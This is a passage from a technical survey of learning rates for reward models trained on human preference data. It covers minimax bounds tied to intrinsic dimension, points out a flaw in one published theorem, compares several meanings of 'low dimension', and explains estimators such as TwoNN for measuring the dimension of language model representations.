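A second experiment, which added Gaussian noise in up to 100 dimensions to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, gives weaker support. It measured how fast test error fell between 100 and 500 examples. The exponent fell only from 0.20 without noise to 0.16 with 100 noisy dimensions. The paper's estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST range from 13 to 37. If $\beta$ is chosen so that the formula gives 0.20 for the clean images, the formula predicts less than 0.1 for the noisiest ones. The exponent probably fell less than predicted because the noise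 had a variance of only 0.01, and a few hundred examples are too few to resolve structure at that scale.

### Why no method can do better in general

An upper bound alone cannot show that $d$ governs the rate, so the argument also needs a lower bound. Nakada and Imaizumi prove that for any method, there is some $\beta$-smooth function and some data distribution of dimension at most $d$ for which the expected squared error is at least a constant times

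$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. A version of the result also holds for a fixed manifold, so the exponent would be the same even if the learner already knew exactly where the data lie.

The bump argument from the previous section explains why. Only $h^{-d}$ cells now contain data, with about $nh^d$ ratings in each, so $d$ appears in the exponent.

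This reasoning requires the data to be spread fairly evenly over the manifold. Nakada and Imaizumi's proof for a fixed manifold omits this assumption. It counts functions that differ by at least $\epsilon$ somewhere, but squared error averages over the data. If almost all responses fell in a few cells, a learner could ignore the bumps elsewhere with little increase in average error. When the data are evenly spread, the bump argument fills this gap in the proof.

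### Comparisons instead of ratings

The lower bound also holds for comparisons. They cannot be more informative than ratings, because a Bradley–Terry label gives only the order of two noisy ratings.

Suppose that an annotator privately forms a rating $U_i=r^*(x,y_i)+G_i$ of each response, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The annotator reports only which rating is higher. A standard calculation gives

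$$P(U_1>U_2)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

which is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Anyone who holds $2n$ such ratings can therefore turn them into $n$ comparisons. If some method learned faster from comparisons than any method can learn from ratings, the holder of the ratings could make the conversion and use that method, which is a contradiction.

Nakada and Imaizumi assume Gaussian noise, but the bump argument also works for Gumbel noise. Shifting a standard Gumbel variable by a small amount $\delta$ gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\delta^2/2$, the same as for a Gaussian variable with variance 1, so detecting a bump of height $h^\beta$ still takes on the order of $h^{-2\beta}$ ratings. Ignoring a constant for each prompt in the error doesn't make the problem easier, because one constant cannot cancel bumps that point in opposite directions among the responses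 to that prompt.

When two responses are equally good, a comparison label carries about half as much information about a small change in their reward difference as separate ratings of the two responses do. When the true difference is 5, it carries about 1.3% as much. If rewards are bounded, this fraction stays above a fixed positive value, so using comparisons changes the constant but not the exponent.

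The same holds for the upper bound. If a developer fits Chen and colleagues' networks by minimising log loss, and the analysis uses both refinements from the previous section (localization and the flatness of the loss around the true reward), the squared error in reward differences is of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithms. With coverage, accurate differences imply accurate rewards. If the two responses to each prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, the mean squared error in their differences is exactly twice the squared error of the reward after centring. The reward can still be inaccurate on responses that the distribution rarely produces.

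With all five premises in place, then, the exponent for reward learning is $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$, and no method can improve it for every $\beta$-smooth reward.

### A theorem for preference data

*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives the main published result that applies the manifold argument to preference data. The 2023 work on policy evaluation mentioned in the first section is an earlier version of this paper. It studies off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how much reward a different policy would earn. The method learns a reward function from preferences, then uses it to estimate the policy's value.

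Their setting is a sequence of states and actions. With a single step, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. They assume that state-action pairs lie on a compact $d$-dimensional manifold in $\mathbb{R}^D$ with positive reach, as Chen and colleagues do. They also add an assumption about the reward itself:

$$r^*(x,y)=f\big(\psi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\psi$ maps each pair to $q$ features and $f$ converts the features into a reward between 0 and 1. Both functions are $\beta$-Hölder. For example, if people cared only about how accurate, clear and polite a response is, $q$ would be 3, however many ways there are to write a response. This $q$ is the reward feature dimension.

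The labels differ slightly from ordinary comparisons because each annotator chooses among two candidates and a fixed third option whose reward is zero. The third option sets the constant that pairwise comparisons leave undetermined. The information argument above still applies, because picking the highest of three Gumbel ratings produces these choice probabilities, and the rating of an option with known reward adds no information about the unknown rewards.

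For a network of suitable size, Li and colleagues state that the expected squared error of the learned reward is at most of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+2q)}$$

up to logarithms. Neither $d$ nor $D$ appears in the exponent.

Li and colleagues get $2q$ where one would expect $q$ because they, like Luo and colleagues, bound the error in choice probabilities by the network's approximation error, when the square of that error would be enough. Li and colleagues' stochastic term is already of the sharper kind, so their exponent falls between Luo and colleagues' and the classical one. For $\beta=2$ and ten dimensions, the exponents are 1/7 for Luo and colleagues, 1/6 for Li and colleagues, and 2/7 for the classical rate.

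The error in the final value estimate comes partly from learning how states change and partly from learning the reward. The reward part grows with the mismatch between the responses annotators compared and those the policy produces. If no response is more than 100 times as likely under the policy as in the comparison data, the mismatch multiplies the average reward error by at most 10.

Li and colleagues conclude that their theorem explains why a small preference dataset is enough to fine-tune a large model. When $q$ is much smaller than $d$ and the reward is smoother than the policy's value function, the bound requires far fewer comparisons than observed transitions between states. With $\beta=2$ for both functions, $d=20$ and $q=2$, the error from transitions falls as their number to the power $-1/12$, and the error from $n$ comparisons falls as $n^{-1/4}$. By this calculation, 100 comparisons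 would reduce the error as much as a million transitions.

Part of this explanation is circular. Li and colleagues justify the assumption that $\psi$ is low-dimensional by citing studies in which models learned human preferences from small datasets, and inferring that rewards must depend on few features. They then use the assumption to explain why small datasets suffice. The theorem can't explain this without independent evidence about $q$.

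### Testing the theorem with a single feature

The theorem as stated also has a problem, because its feature assumption excludes no $\beta$-smooth reward with values between 0 and 1. Take any such reward $r^*$, let $\psi=r^*$, and let $f$ be the identity, $f(u)=u$. Then $r^*=f(\psi)$ and both functions are smooth enough, so $r^*$ satisfies the assumption with a single feature ($q=1$).

With $q=1$, the stated upper bound becomes $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+2)}$, while the lower bound for a $d$-dimensional manifold is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. When $d$ is above 2, the upper bound falls faster than the lower bound, so they can't both be right for all smooth rewards. For example, with $\beta=2$ and $d=20$, the upper bound is $n^{-2/3}$ and the lower bound is $n^{-1/6}$. At a million comparisons, these factors are 0.0001 and 0.1.

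Li and colleagues don't treat $\psi$ as known. Their proof approximates $f$ with one network and $\psi$ with another, and the learner fits both from the comparisons. The problem is the size of the network for $\psi$. They use a lemma from earlier work, which requires about $\epsilon^{-(\text{input dimension})/\beta}$ weights to approximate a smooth function within $\epsilon$. For $f$, whose inputs are the $q$ features, this gives $\epsilon^{-q/\beta}$. They use the same count for $\psi$, but its inputs are points on the $d$-dimensional manifold, and $q is the number of its outputs.

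The correct count for $\psi$ is about $q\,\epsilon^{-d/\beta}$ weights. Later in the same paper, Li and colleagues apply the lemma this way to approximate the value function on the same manifold with $\epsilon^{-d/\beta}$ weights. A different network design can't improve this rate in general. Chen and colleagues cite a classical result that any scheme whose parameters depend continuously on the function needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-d/\beta}$ parameters to approximate every function of this smoothness.

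In the single-feature example, the mistake is that the proof treats $\psi$ as a function of one variable, even though all the difficulty of learning $r^*$ now lies in $\psi$.

If we replace $q$ with $d$ in the network for $\psi$ and leave the rest of the proof unchanged, we get the bound $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+2d)}$ whenever $q \le d$. If we also use the square of the approximation error, we recover the minimax rate. The table compares these bounds for $\beta=2$, $d=20$ and $q=1$.

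| Bound on squared error | Falls as | Factor at a million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, as stated | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.0001 |
| With the network for $\psi$ sized by $d$ | $n^{-1/11}$ | 0.285 |
| With the squared approximation error too | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.1 |
| Lower bound for any method | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.1 |

### When the number of features can set the rate

A version of the theorem holds if $\psi$ is known before comparisons are collected. The learner then estimates a function of $q$ variables, and the stated rate holds for any $d$ and $D$. Using the squared approximation error improves the rate to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+q)}$. Pretraining might supply such a $\psi$, but a frozen representation with 4,096 coordinates is not enough by itself, because someone still has to find the $q$ features within it.

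Learning the features can take relatively few comparisons if they have a simple form. When $s$ weights are enough to describe $\psi$, learning them adds an error of roughly $s/n$. For example, if each of the $q$ features is a weighted sum of the representation's $D$ coordinates, then $s=qD$. Five features with $D=4{,}096$ require 20,480 weights, so 410,000 comparisons reduce the added error to roughly 0.05.

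The features may also be much smoother than the function that combines them. If $\psi$ has smoothness $\gamma$, learning it contributes an error of order $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+d)}$, and learning $f$ contributes $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+q)}$. The slower rate dominates, so $q$ determines the overall rate only if $\gamma/d$ is at least $\beta/q$. With $\beta=2$, $q=2$ and $d=20$, the features would need a smoothness of at least 20.

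If none of these conditions holds, $d$ sets the rate again. In the earlier example with two features, 100 comparisons appeared to match a million transitions. If the model also has to learn an arbitrary $\psi$ with $\beta=2$ from the comparisons, matching a million transitions takes about a million comparisons, even with the sharper analysis. So a small $q$ can explain small preference datasets only if pretraining has already made the relevant features known or easy to extract, and Li and colleagues' theorem does not show that it has.

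## Which dimension matters: responses, reward, parameters or spectrum

Li and colleagues' theorem is flawed because they used $q$ where the argument requires $d$. Such mistakes are easy to make because researchers use "low-dimensional" for at least five different quantities. Any one can be small while the others are large, and each would control a different learning rate.

| Quantity | What it measures | How error falls with $n$ |
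|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, $d$ | Coordinates needed locally to describe the set of representations | Squared error: $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ |
| Reward feature dimension, $q$ | Features of a response that affect its reward | Squared error: $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+q)}$, if the features are easy to learn |
| Parameter directions, $p$ | Directions in which the network's weights need to move during fine-tuning | Excess loss: about $p/n$ |
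| Spectral decay, $a$ | How fast the eigenvalues of a kernel or covariance matrix fall | Regret: $n^{-a/(a+2)}$ in the best case |
| Annotator directions, $k$ | Independent ways in which annotators' rewards differ | Regret: $\sqrt{(m+D)k/n}$, with $m$ recorded attributes per annotator |

### Intrinsic dimension belongs to a representation

The intrinsic dimension $d$ of a set of responses depends on how we measure the distance between them. By spelling, a program is very close to a copy with one changed character, and a sentence is far from its French translation. A language model may represent the two programs very differently and the two sentences almost identically. If we measure distance between the model's representations, $d$ depends on the model and the layer, and it can change when developers train the network beneath the reward head.

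A lower $d$ is not always an improvement, because a representation can reduce $d$ by making the reward rougher. An extreme case uses a space-filling curve, a continuous path that passes through every point of a cube. Suppose that responses fill a 20-dimensional cube, and we replace the 20 coordinates of each response with one number, its position along such a curve. The set of responses is now one-dimensional. However, a step of length $s$ along the curve can cover a distance of about $s^{1/20}$ in the cube, so even a step of one millionth can cross half of it. A reward with $\beta=1$ in the cube has only $\beta=1/20$ along the curve. The exponent becomes

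$$\frac{2/20}{2/20+1}=\frac{2}{2+20}=\frac1{11},$$

which is the same as before. So $\beta$ and $d$ have to come from the same representation.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that measure similarity differently. An explicit reward model, like the models described so far, has a scalar head on the representation. An implicit one has no head, and its reward is a constant times $\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is that probability before training. Developers can build both from the same language model and train them on the same comparisons with the same loss.

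Suppose that only the head of the explicit model changes during training. One small training step on a comparison between $y^+$ and $y^-$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, by

$$\eta\,g\,\big\langle \phi(\bar x,\bar y),\;\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong preference. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation aligns better with the preferred response's representation than with the rejected one's. The words in $\bar y$ affect this change only through its representation.

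The corresponding formula for the implicit model sums inner products over pairs of tokens, one from each response. The coefficient of each product is positive when the two tokens match and can be negative when they differ. Raising the reward of a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, an implicit model with a fixed representation stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data.

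They also tested this on longer responses. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both ordered every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ordered every pair correctly, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general chat. Averaged over six language models, accuracy on held-out pairs was 75.2% for explicit models and 64.6% for implicit ones. On paraphrased or translated responses, these figures fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. But on mathematics and code, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. So hidden representations can help a model generalise to new wording without helping it generalise to new subjects. An estimate of $d$ from these representations describes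 only the distances the explicit model uses, and only for the kinds of response in the sample.

### Rewards built in stages

For the reward feature dimension $q$ to set the rate, the features must also be easy to learn. Schmidt-Hieber makes this precise for functions built in stages, $f=g_L\circ\dots\circ g_0$, where each stage takes the outputs of the one before. Each output of stage $i$ depends on at most $t_i$ inputs and has smoothness $\beta_i$. Up to logarithms, a suitable network learns $f$ with squared error

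$$\max_i\; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},\qquad \beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{\ell>i}\min(\beta_\ell,1).$$

The slowest stage determines the overall rate. The product lowers a stage's effective smoothness when later stages are rough, because rough stages magnify small errors in their inputs.

Suppose that a reward combines three features, each feature depends on two coordinates of the representation, and every function has smoothness $\beta=2$. The features contribute an error factor of $n^{-2/3}$, and the function that combines them contributes $n^{-4/7}$. The second factor is larger, about 0.0004 at a million examples. If the combining function has smoothness 1/2 instead, the two factors become $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/4}$, and the larger one rises to about 0.03. Schmidt-Hieber also proves a matching lower bound for inputs spread over the whole cube, provided that no stage uses more variables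 than earlier stages supply.

The theorem also covers features that are weighted sums of many coordinates, which are more likely in a language model than functions of two coordinates. A sum of 4,096 variables has $t=4{,}096$, but it does not limit the exponent because it is infinitely smooth. A reward of the form $h(x_1+\dots+x_D)$, where $h$ has smoothness $\beta$, therefore has the one-dimensional rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. The constants still depend on $D$, and the theorem does not give their values.

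Only some methods benefit from this structure. For the same functions with $\beta\le 1$, Schmidt-Hieber proves that wavelet estimators, which add up fixed local patterns, achieve an error rate no better than $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$. With $\beta=1$, $D=20$ and a million examples, the factor is 0.0001 for networks and 0.285 for wavelets.

### Directions in the space of weights

In work on fine-tuning, "intrinsic dimension" usually refers to a network's weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measures it by training only $p$ numbers $z$ and setting the weights to $\theta_0+Pz$, where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights and $P$ is a fixed random projection. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $p$ that gives 90% of the full fine-tuning score.

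RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 directions to recognise paraphrased sentences in the MRPC dataset and 774 to recognise duplicate questions in QQP. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. The number of directions needed also fell as pretraining went on, so pretraining seems to make later tasks easier to describe as a small change to the weights. However, the threshold for success is lenient, at 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gave a reward model 75% accuracy, 67.5% would count as success, which is only 70% of the improvement over guessing.

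A small $p$ limits how many different models training can produce, and this leads to a bound on overfitting. If we store each of the $p$ numbers in 16 bits, there are $2^{16p}$ possible models. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the gap between training and test accuracy, for all of them at once, to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{16\,p\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

For QQP, with 363,000 training examples, this is 0.11. For MRPC, with 3,700, it is 0.56, which is too large to be informative on a task where guessing is right about half the time. Localization improves the rate to $p/n$, but for MRPC this is still about 0.6 if we count 16 bits per direction. So although 207 is small, it does not by itself explain why 3,700 examples are enough.

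The number of directions also depends on how the model learns. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths word problems. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it to 83%. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Some of the 15-point gain may come from learning the answer format, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model's accuracy on these problems as 88.2%.

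The task also affects $p$. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an image classifier needed more directions to learn CIFAR-100 (100 classes) than CIFAR-10 (10 classes), although the number of parameters was almost the same. So $p$ depends on the model, task and training method together, and does not measure how many coordinates describe the responses.

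### Decay of a spectrum

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Its eigenvalues rank patterns by how strongly they contribute to the functions the kernel favours. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, a learner can ignore all but the first few patterns. *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits* (Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt, 2023) uses kernel eigenvalues to analyse reward learning. The learner in the paper chooses $n$ policies to test, receives a noisy score for each, fits a reward by ridge regression, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward.

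Suppose that the $j$-th eigenvalue is about $j^{-a}$. In the simplest case, the learner tests the $J$ leading directions $n/J$ times each. Noise adds a squared error of about $J/n$ in each direction, or $J^2/n$ in total, and the directions it ignores add at most about $J^{-a}$. These are equal when $J=n^{1/(a+2)}$. For a fixed true reward, the regret then falls as

$$n^{-a/(a+2)}.$$

This holds when the learner may choose any policy in a unit ball. For more general sets of policies, the exponent in the bound is half as large.

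In a simulation with $a=0.75$, the formula predicts an exponent of 0.27, and Bhatia and colleagues measured 0.28 as $n$ rose from 256 to 4,096. When they raised the number of coordinates from 32 to 8,192 with $n$ fixed, the regret levelled off. A high ambient dimension therefore does little harm if the spectrum decays. But they chose the spectrum and used scores instead of comparisons as feedback, so the simulation checks the theorem but gives no information about the spectra of real preference data.

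Spectral decay and intrinsic dimension can disagree completely. Consider the curve

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 2048t,\ \sin 2048t).$$

A curve in 4,096 dimensions has intrinsic dimension $d=1$, because a single number $t$ locates any point on it. For some curves, when $t is uniformly distributed, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The 4,096 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are then equal, so the spectrum does not decay. Conversely, a cloud of points with variance $j^{-2}$ in the $j$-th direction has $d=4{,}096$, but its first 100 directions contain over 99% of the variance.

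For some kernels, the rate of eigenvalue decay does depend on dimension. In the Matérn family, which is often used to model smooth functions, the eigenvalues decay as $j^{-(1+2\nu/D)}$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $D$ is the number of coordinates. With $\nu=2$, they decay as $j^{-1.2}$ for 20 coordinates and about $j^{-1.001}$ for 4,096. It is therefore hard to interpret a quickly decaying spectrum without knowing which kernel or covariance matrix it comes from.

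### Directions in which annotators differ

Annotators can disagree in a few ways or in many. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, describe each annotator by a vector $u$ of $m$ attributes, such as age and education, and model the reward as

$$r^*(u,x,y)=u^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y).$$

The matrix $\Theta$ has $mD$ entries. If its rank is $k$, every annotator's reward is a mixture of the same $k$ reward functions, and about $(m+D)k$ numbers describe the matrix. The regret bound then falls from order $\sqrt{mD/n}$ to order $\sqrt{(m+D)k/n}$. With $m=50$ attributes, $D=4{,}096$ and $k=5$, the number of values needed to describe $\Theta$ drops from 204,800 to about 20,730, so the same regret guarantee requires about a tenth as many comparisons.

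Low rank reduces the number of samples needed to learn different rewards for different people, but it does not make any single reward easier to learn, because $D$ stays in the bound even when $k=1$.

Finding the directions from ordinary preference data is harder. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) took 550,000 comparisons, subtracted the representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, and used the directions in which these differences vary most as reward heads. With a two-billion-parameter model, the leading direction scored 73.5% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of labelled pairs, against 73.3% for a head trained on the same comparisons. Most of the strongest heads were among the first 40 directions. One of them ordered 96.4% of pairs correctly for humour, compared with 69.0% for the trained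 head, but picking the best of 100 heads on a test with fewer than a few hundred pairs inflates the score.

These directions come from the spectrum of differences between responses and do not measure disagreement between annotators. The method pools everyone's labels, and the labels have little effect on the directions because swapping the preferred and rejected responses only reverses the sign of their difference $z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. Random labels would give the same directions, apart from a correction for the average difference. The leading direction may also predict preferences so well because both models in this test were already trained reward models, and that training tends to spread responses out along the direction of reward.

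### Three example rewards

Suppose that representations lie on a set of dimension $d=20$ and that the reward depends on only $q=1$ variable, length, rising up to 300 words and then falling. With $\beta=1$, the squared error of a nearest-neighbour method falls as $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes 2,048 times as many comparisons. The error falls this slowly because the method averages over responses that are similar in all 20 coordinates, although only length affects the reward.

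A feature-learning network does much better if length is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Its error then falls as $n^{-2/3}$, so halving it takes only 2.8 times as much data. A linear head cannot represent a reward that rises and then falls with such a sum, so its error levels off above zero. The linear head can succeed only if pretraining has also supplied coordinates that respond to particular lengths. An estimate based on $d$ would greatly overstate how much data the network needs, and neither $d$ nor $q$ predicts that the linear head fails.

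Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of all 4,096 coordinates. A linear head is the natural way to learn it, and its squared error falls roughly as $4{,}096/n$ whatever $d$ is, unless the representations lie in a smaller flat subspace. The trigonometric curve above has $d = 1$, but a weighted sum of its coordinates can cross zero up to 4,096 times in one circuit, and learning that sum still requires estimating about 4,096 weights.

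A nearest-neighbour method would need several comparisons in each of those thousands of short stretches before its one-dimensional rate became useful. On a 20-dimensional set, its rate would again be $n^{-1/11}$, because simple averaging cannot generally exploit smoothness above $\beta=1$. New features would not help a feature-learning network here. It can match the linear head if training changes the representation very little, but otherwise it may overfit. The reward depends on a single feature, so $q=1$, but the 4,096 weights that define that feature still have to be learned from the comparisons.

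Changing `<` to `<=` can make a program fail its tests and reduce its reward from 1 to 0. If the representations of the two versions are 0.01 apart, the Hölder constant $K$ is at least 100 for $\beta=1$. A nearest-neighbour method would need cells smaller than 0.01 to separate them, and a 20-dimensional unit cube contains $10^{40}$ cells of side 0.01. A linear head can separate the versions if one direction in the representation consistently distinguishes working programs from broken ones, though it may need a large weight on that direction. If there is no such direction, more comparisons will not enable the linear head to separate them.

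A feature-learning network can move the two representations apart, but it then has to learn to recognise bugs from the comparisons. If it has not learned most of this in pretraining, it could need a very large number of comparisons. Both $d$ and $q$ can be the same as in the length example, with 20 dimensions and a single feature, but that feature now records whether the program works, which is harder to compute than length.

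*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) puts rewards in a matrix with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each possible next token. The matrices its reward models learned for toxicity and sentiment had low rank, but the paper also gives an example of a rule that requires high rank. The rule allows each first name in a list with its own surname and blocks it with every surname earlier in the list. With 5,000 names, the matrix must have rank 5,000, whatever values fill the unspecified entries. A model that scores next tokens by an inner product of 4,096-coordinate vectors therefore can't reproduce it exactly.

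### Are preference criteria low-dimensional?

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method that replaces reward-model training with written criteria. For each comparison, a language model proposes a criterion that explains the preference. If a language-model judge cannot recover the preference using the criterion, the method revises the criterion, up to ten times. The method then keeps a varied subset of the criteria and adds them to the judge's instructions. After 70 comparisons, it had about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings.

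With these criteria, the judge Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. A reward model of the same size, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues attribute the roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data to the "low intrinsic dimensionality of human preference criteria".

Most of the saving comes from the judge's pretraining and later training, in which it had already learned to recognise an accurate or clear answer. The 70 comparisons only had to indicate which qualities to look for. Without using any of them, the same judge scored 74.37% with no criteria and 78.93% with a prompt that people had written for a different benchmark, and the second score already beat the trained reward model's. The larger judge Qwen3-32B scored 83.22% with the hand-written prompt and 82.27% with the learned criteria.

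The claim concerns one of the five quantities, the reward feature dimension $q$. The method compares criteria with one another and never measures the set of responses, so it provides no evidence about $d$. It also doesn't address $p$, because it trains no weights.

The evidence that $q$ is small is weak too. The researchers fixed the number of headings at five in advance. They infer that about 60 criteria are enough from a diversity score that stopped rising, but the formula for this score makes it level off in any case. For $m$ completely unrelated criteria with embeddings of length 1, their settings give a score of

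$$\frac m2\ln\!\left(1+\frac4m\right),$$

which is 1.94 at $m=60$ and never exceeds 2. Further criteria would add almost nothing even if each one were entirely new, and a slight overlap is enough to make the score fall. The accuracy results are better evidence. They show that a few dozen written criteria can guide a capable judge well, which fits the case where $q$ is small and the model can already recognise the features.

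## Estimating the intrinsic dimension of language model representations

A learning rate that depends on $d$ helps a developer only if someone can measure $d$. Researchers run a sample of texts through the model and estimate $d$ from the distances between the resulting vectors. If the sample points evenly cover a $d$-dimensional set, the number within distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$. Doubling $r$ therefore doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions.

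### The TwoNN estimator

TwoNN (Facco et al., 2017) estimates intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and assume that the data cover a $d$-dimensional patch evenly at least as far out as $r_2$. For a given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The inner ball of radius $ur_2$ has a share $u^d$ of the volume, so $P(r_1\le ur_2)=u^d$. The ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ exceeds $t$ when $r_1$ is below $r_2/t$, which gives

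$$P(\mu>t)=t^{-d},\qquad t\ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto law with exponent $d$. The density of the points has cancelled out, so nobody needs to know it. The logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. For a sample of $m$ points, the log-likelihood is $m\ln d-(d+1)\sum_i\ln\mu_i$, and it is largest at

$$\hat d=\frac{m}{\sum_{i=1}^m\ln\mu_i}.$$

Suppose that five points have the ratios 1.03, 1.05, 1.08, 1.10 and 1.02. Their logarithms add up to 0.270, so the estimate is $5/0.270$, or about 18.5. If the fourth ratio were 1.20 instead of 1.10, the estimate would drop to 14.0. Without the fourth point, the estimate would be 22.8.

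Many researchers fit a line instead. The Pareto law implies that $-\ln(1-F(\mu))=d\ln\mu$, where $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios that are at most $\mu$, so the slope of a line through the origin estimates $d$. The largest ratio must be excluded, because $F=1$ there and the logarithm is infinite. Fitting the other four ratios gives a slope of 19.7. The two methods agree in large samples.

Five ratios are far too few, since a 95% confidence interval for the example runs from 6 to 38. With 5,000 independent ratios, the standard error would be about 0.3. Systematic errors are more serious because a larger sample does not remove them. Half of all ratios are below 1.035 in 20 dimensions and below 1.007 in 100, so a small distortion of the distances can change the estimate a lot. If a point has neighbours at distances 1 and 1.05, and noise spread over thousands of coordinates adds 1 to both squared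 distances, the ratio falls to 1.025 and the estimate nearly doubles.

Duplicates cause the opposite error. If two responses are identical, $r_1=0$ and the ratio is infinite, so one such pair makes the estimate zero unless the researcher removes it.

### Larger neighbourhoods and principal components

Levina and Bickel's maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), from 2004, extends the same reasoning to $k$ neighbours. If $T_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at $x$ is

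$$\hat d(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Researchers then combine the estimates from all points. A plain average is too high by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, an overestimate of 6% for $k=20$ and 100% for $k=3$. The usual remedy is to average the bracketed terms first and then invert the result. With $k=2$, this gives TwoNN. A larger $k$ makes each local estimate less noisy but requires the data to be evenly spread over a wider region.

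The Gride estimator (Denti et al., 2022) compares the distances to neighbours that are further apart in rank, such as the second and fourth or the 32nd and 64th. If the 64th neighbour is 3.5% further away than the 32nd, then increasing the radius of a ball around the point by 3.5% doubles the number of neighbours it contains, so the dimension is about $\ln 2/\ln 1.035$, or 20. Repeating this for several pairs of ranks gives an estimate at each distance scale. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) uses Gride alongside the other two estimators because Gride is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN.

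The linear alternative is to count the principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) needed to reproduce the data acceptably. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) notes that this works well when the data lie on a linear manifold. It fails on curved manifolds. A circle is one-dimensional but has two principal components, and the trigonometric curve in the previous section is one-dimensional but has 4,096. The count also depends on how much variance the researcher is willing to lose.

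### Values for language models

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of text to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with more training data. They ran a 1,024-token passage from each document through a model and kept the final-layer vectors of 32 randomly chosen tokens. They shuffled the vectors from all documents, applied the MLE with $k=20$ to batches of 4,096 vectors and averaged the estimates.

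On The Pile, a large public text collection, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose from 15.56 for a 410-million-parameter model to 20.02 for a 12.8-billion-parameter model. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, it rose from 15.56 to 18.68 when the representation width doubled from 768 to 1,536. It fell as context length increased, from 15.86 for very short sequences to 12.9 for sequences of about 1,024 tokens.

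Havrilla and Liao describe the estimate as fairly stable. It varies little compared with the width of the representation, but the learning rate is sensitive to differences of this size. With $\beta=1$, halving the squared error takes about 175 times as much data if $d=12.9$ and about 2,060 times as much if $d=20.02$.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six models from three families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mabrok used passages from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and took a vector at every token, which gave about 1,800 vectors per layer. Joshi and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and took the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce an answer.

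| Source | Representations | Width | Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
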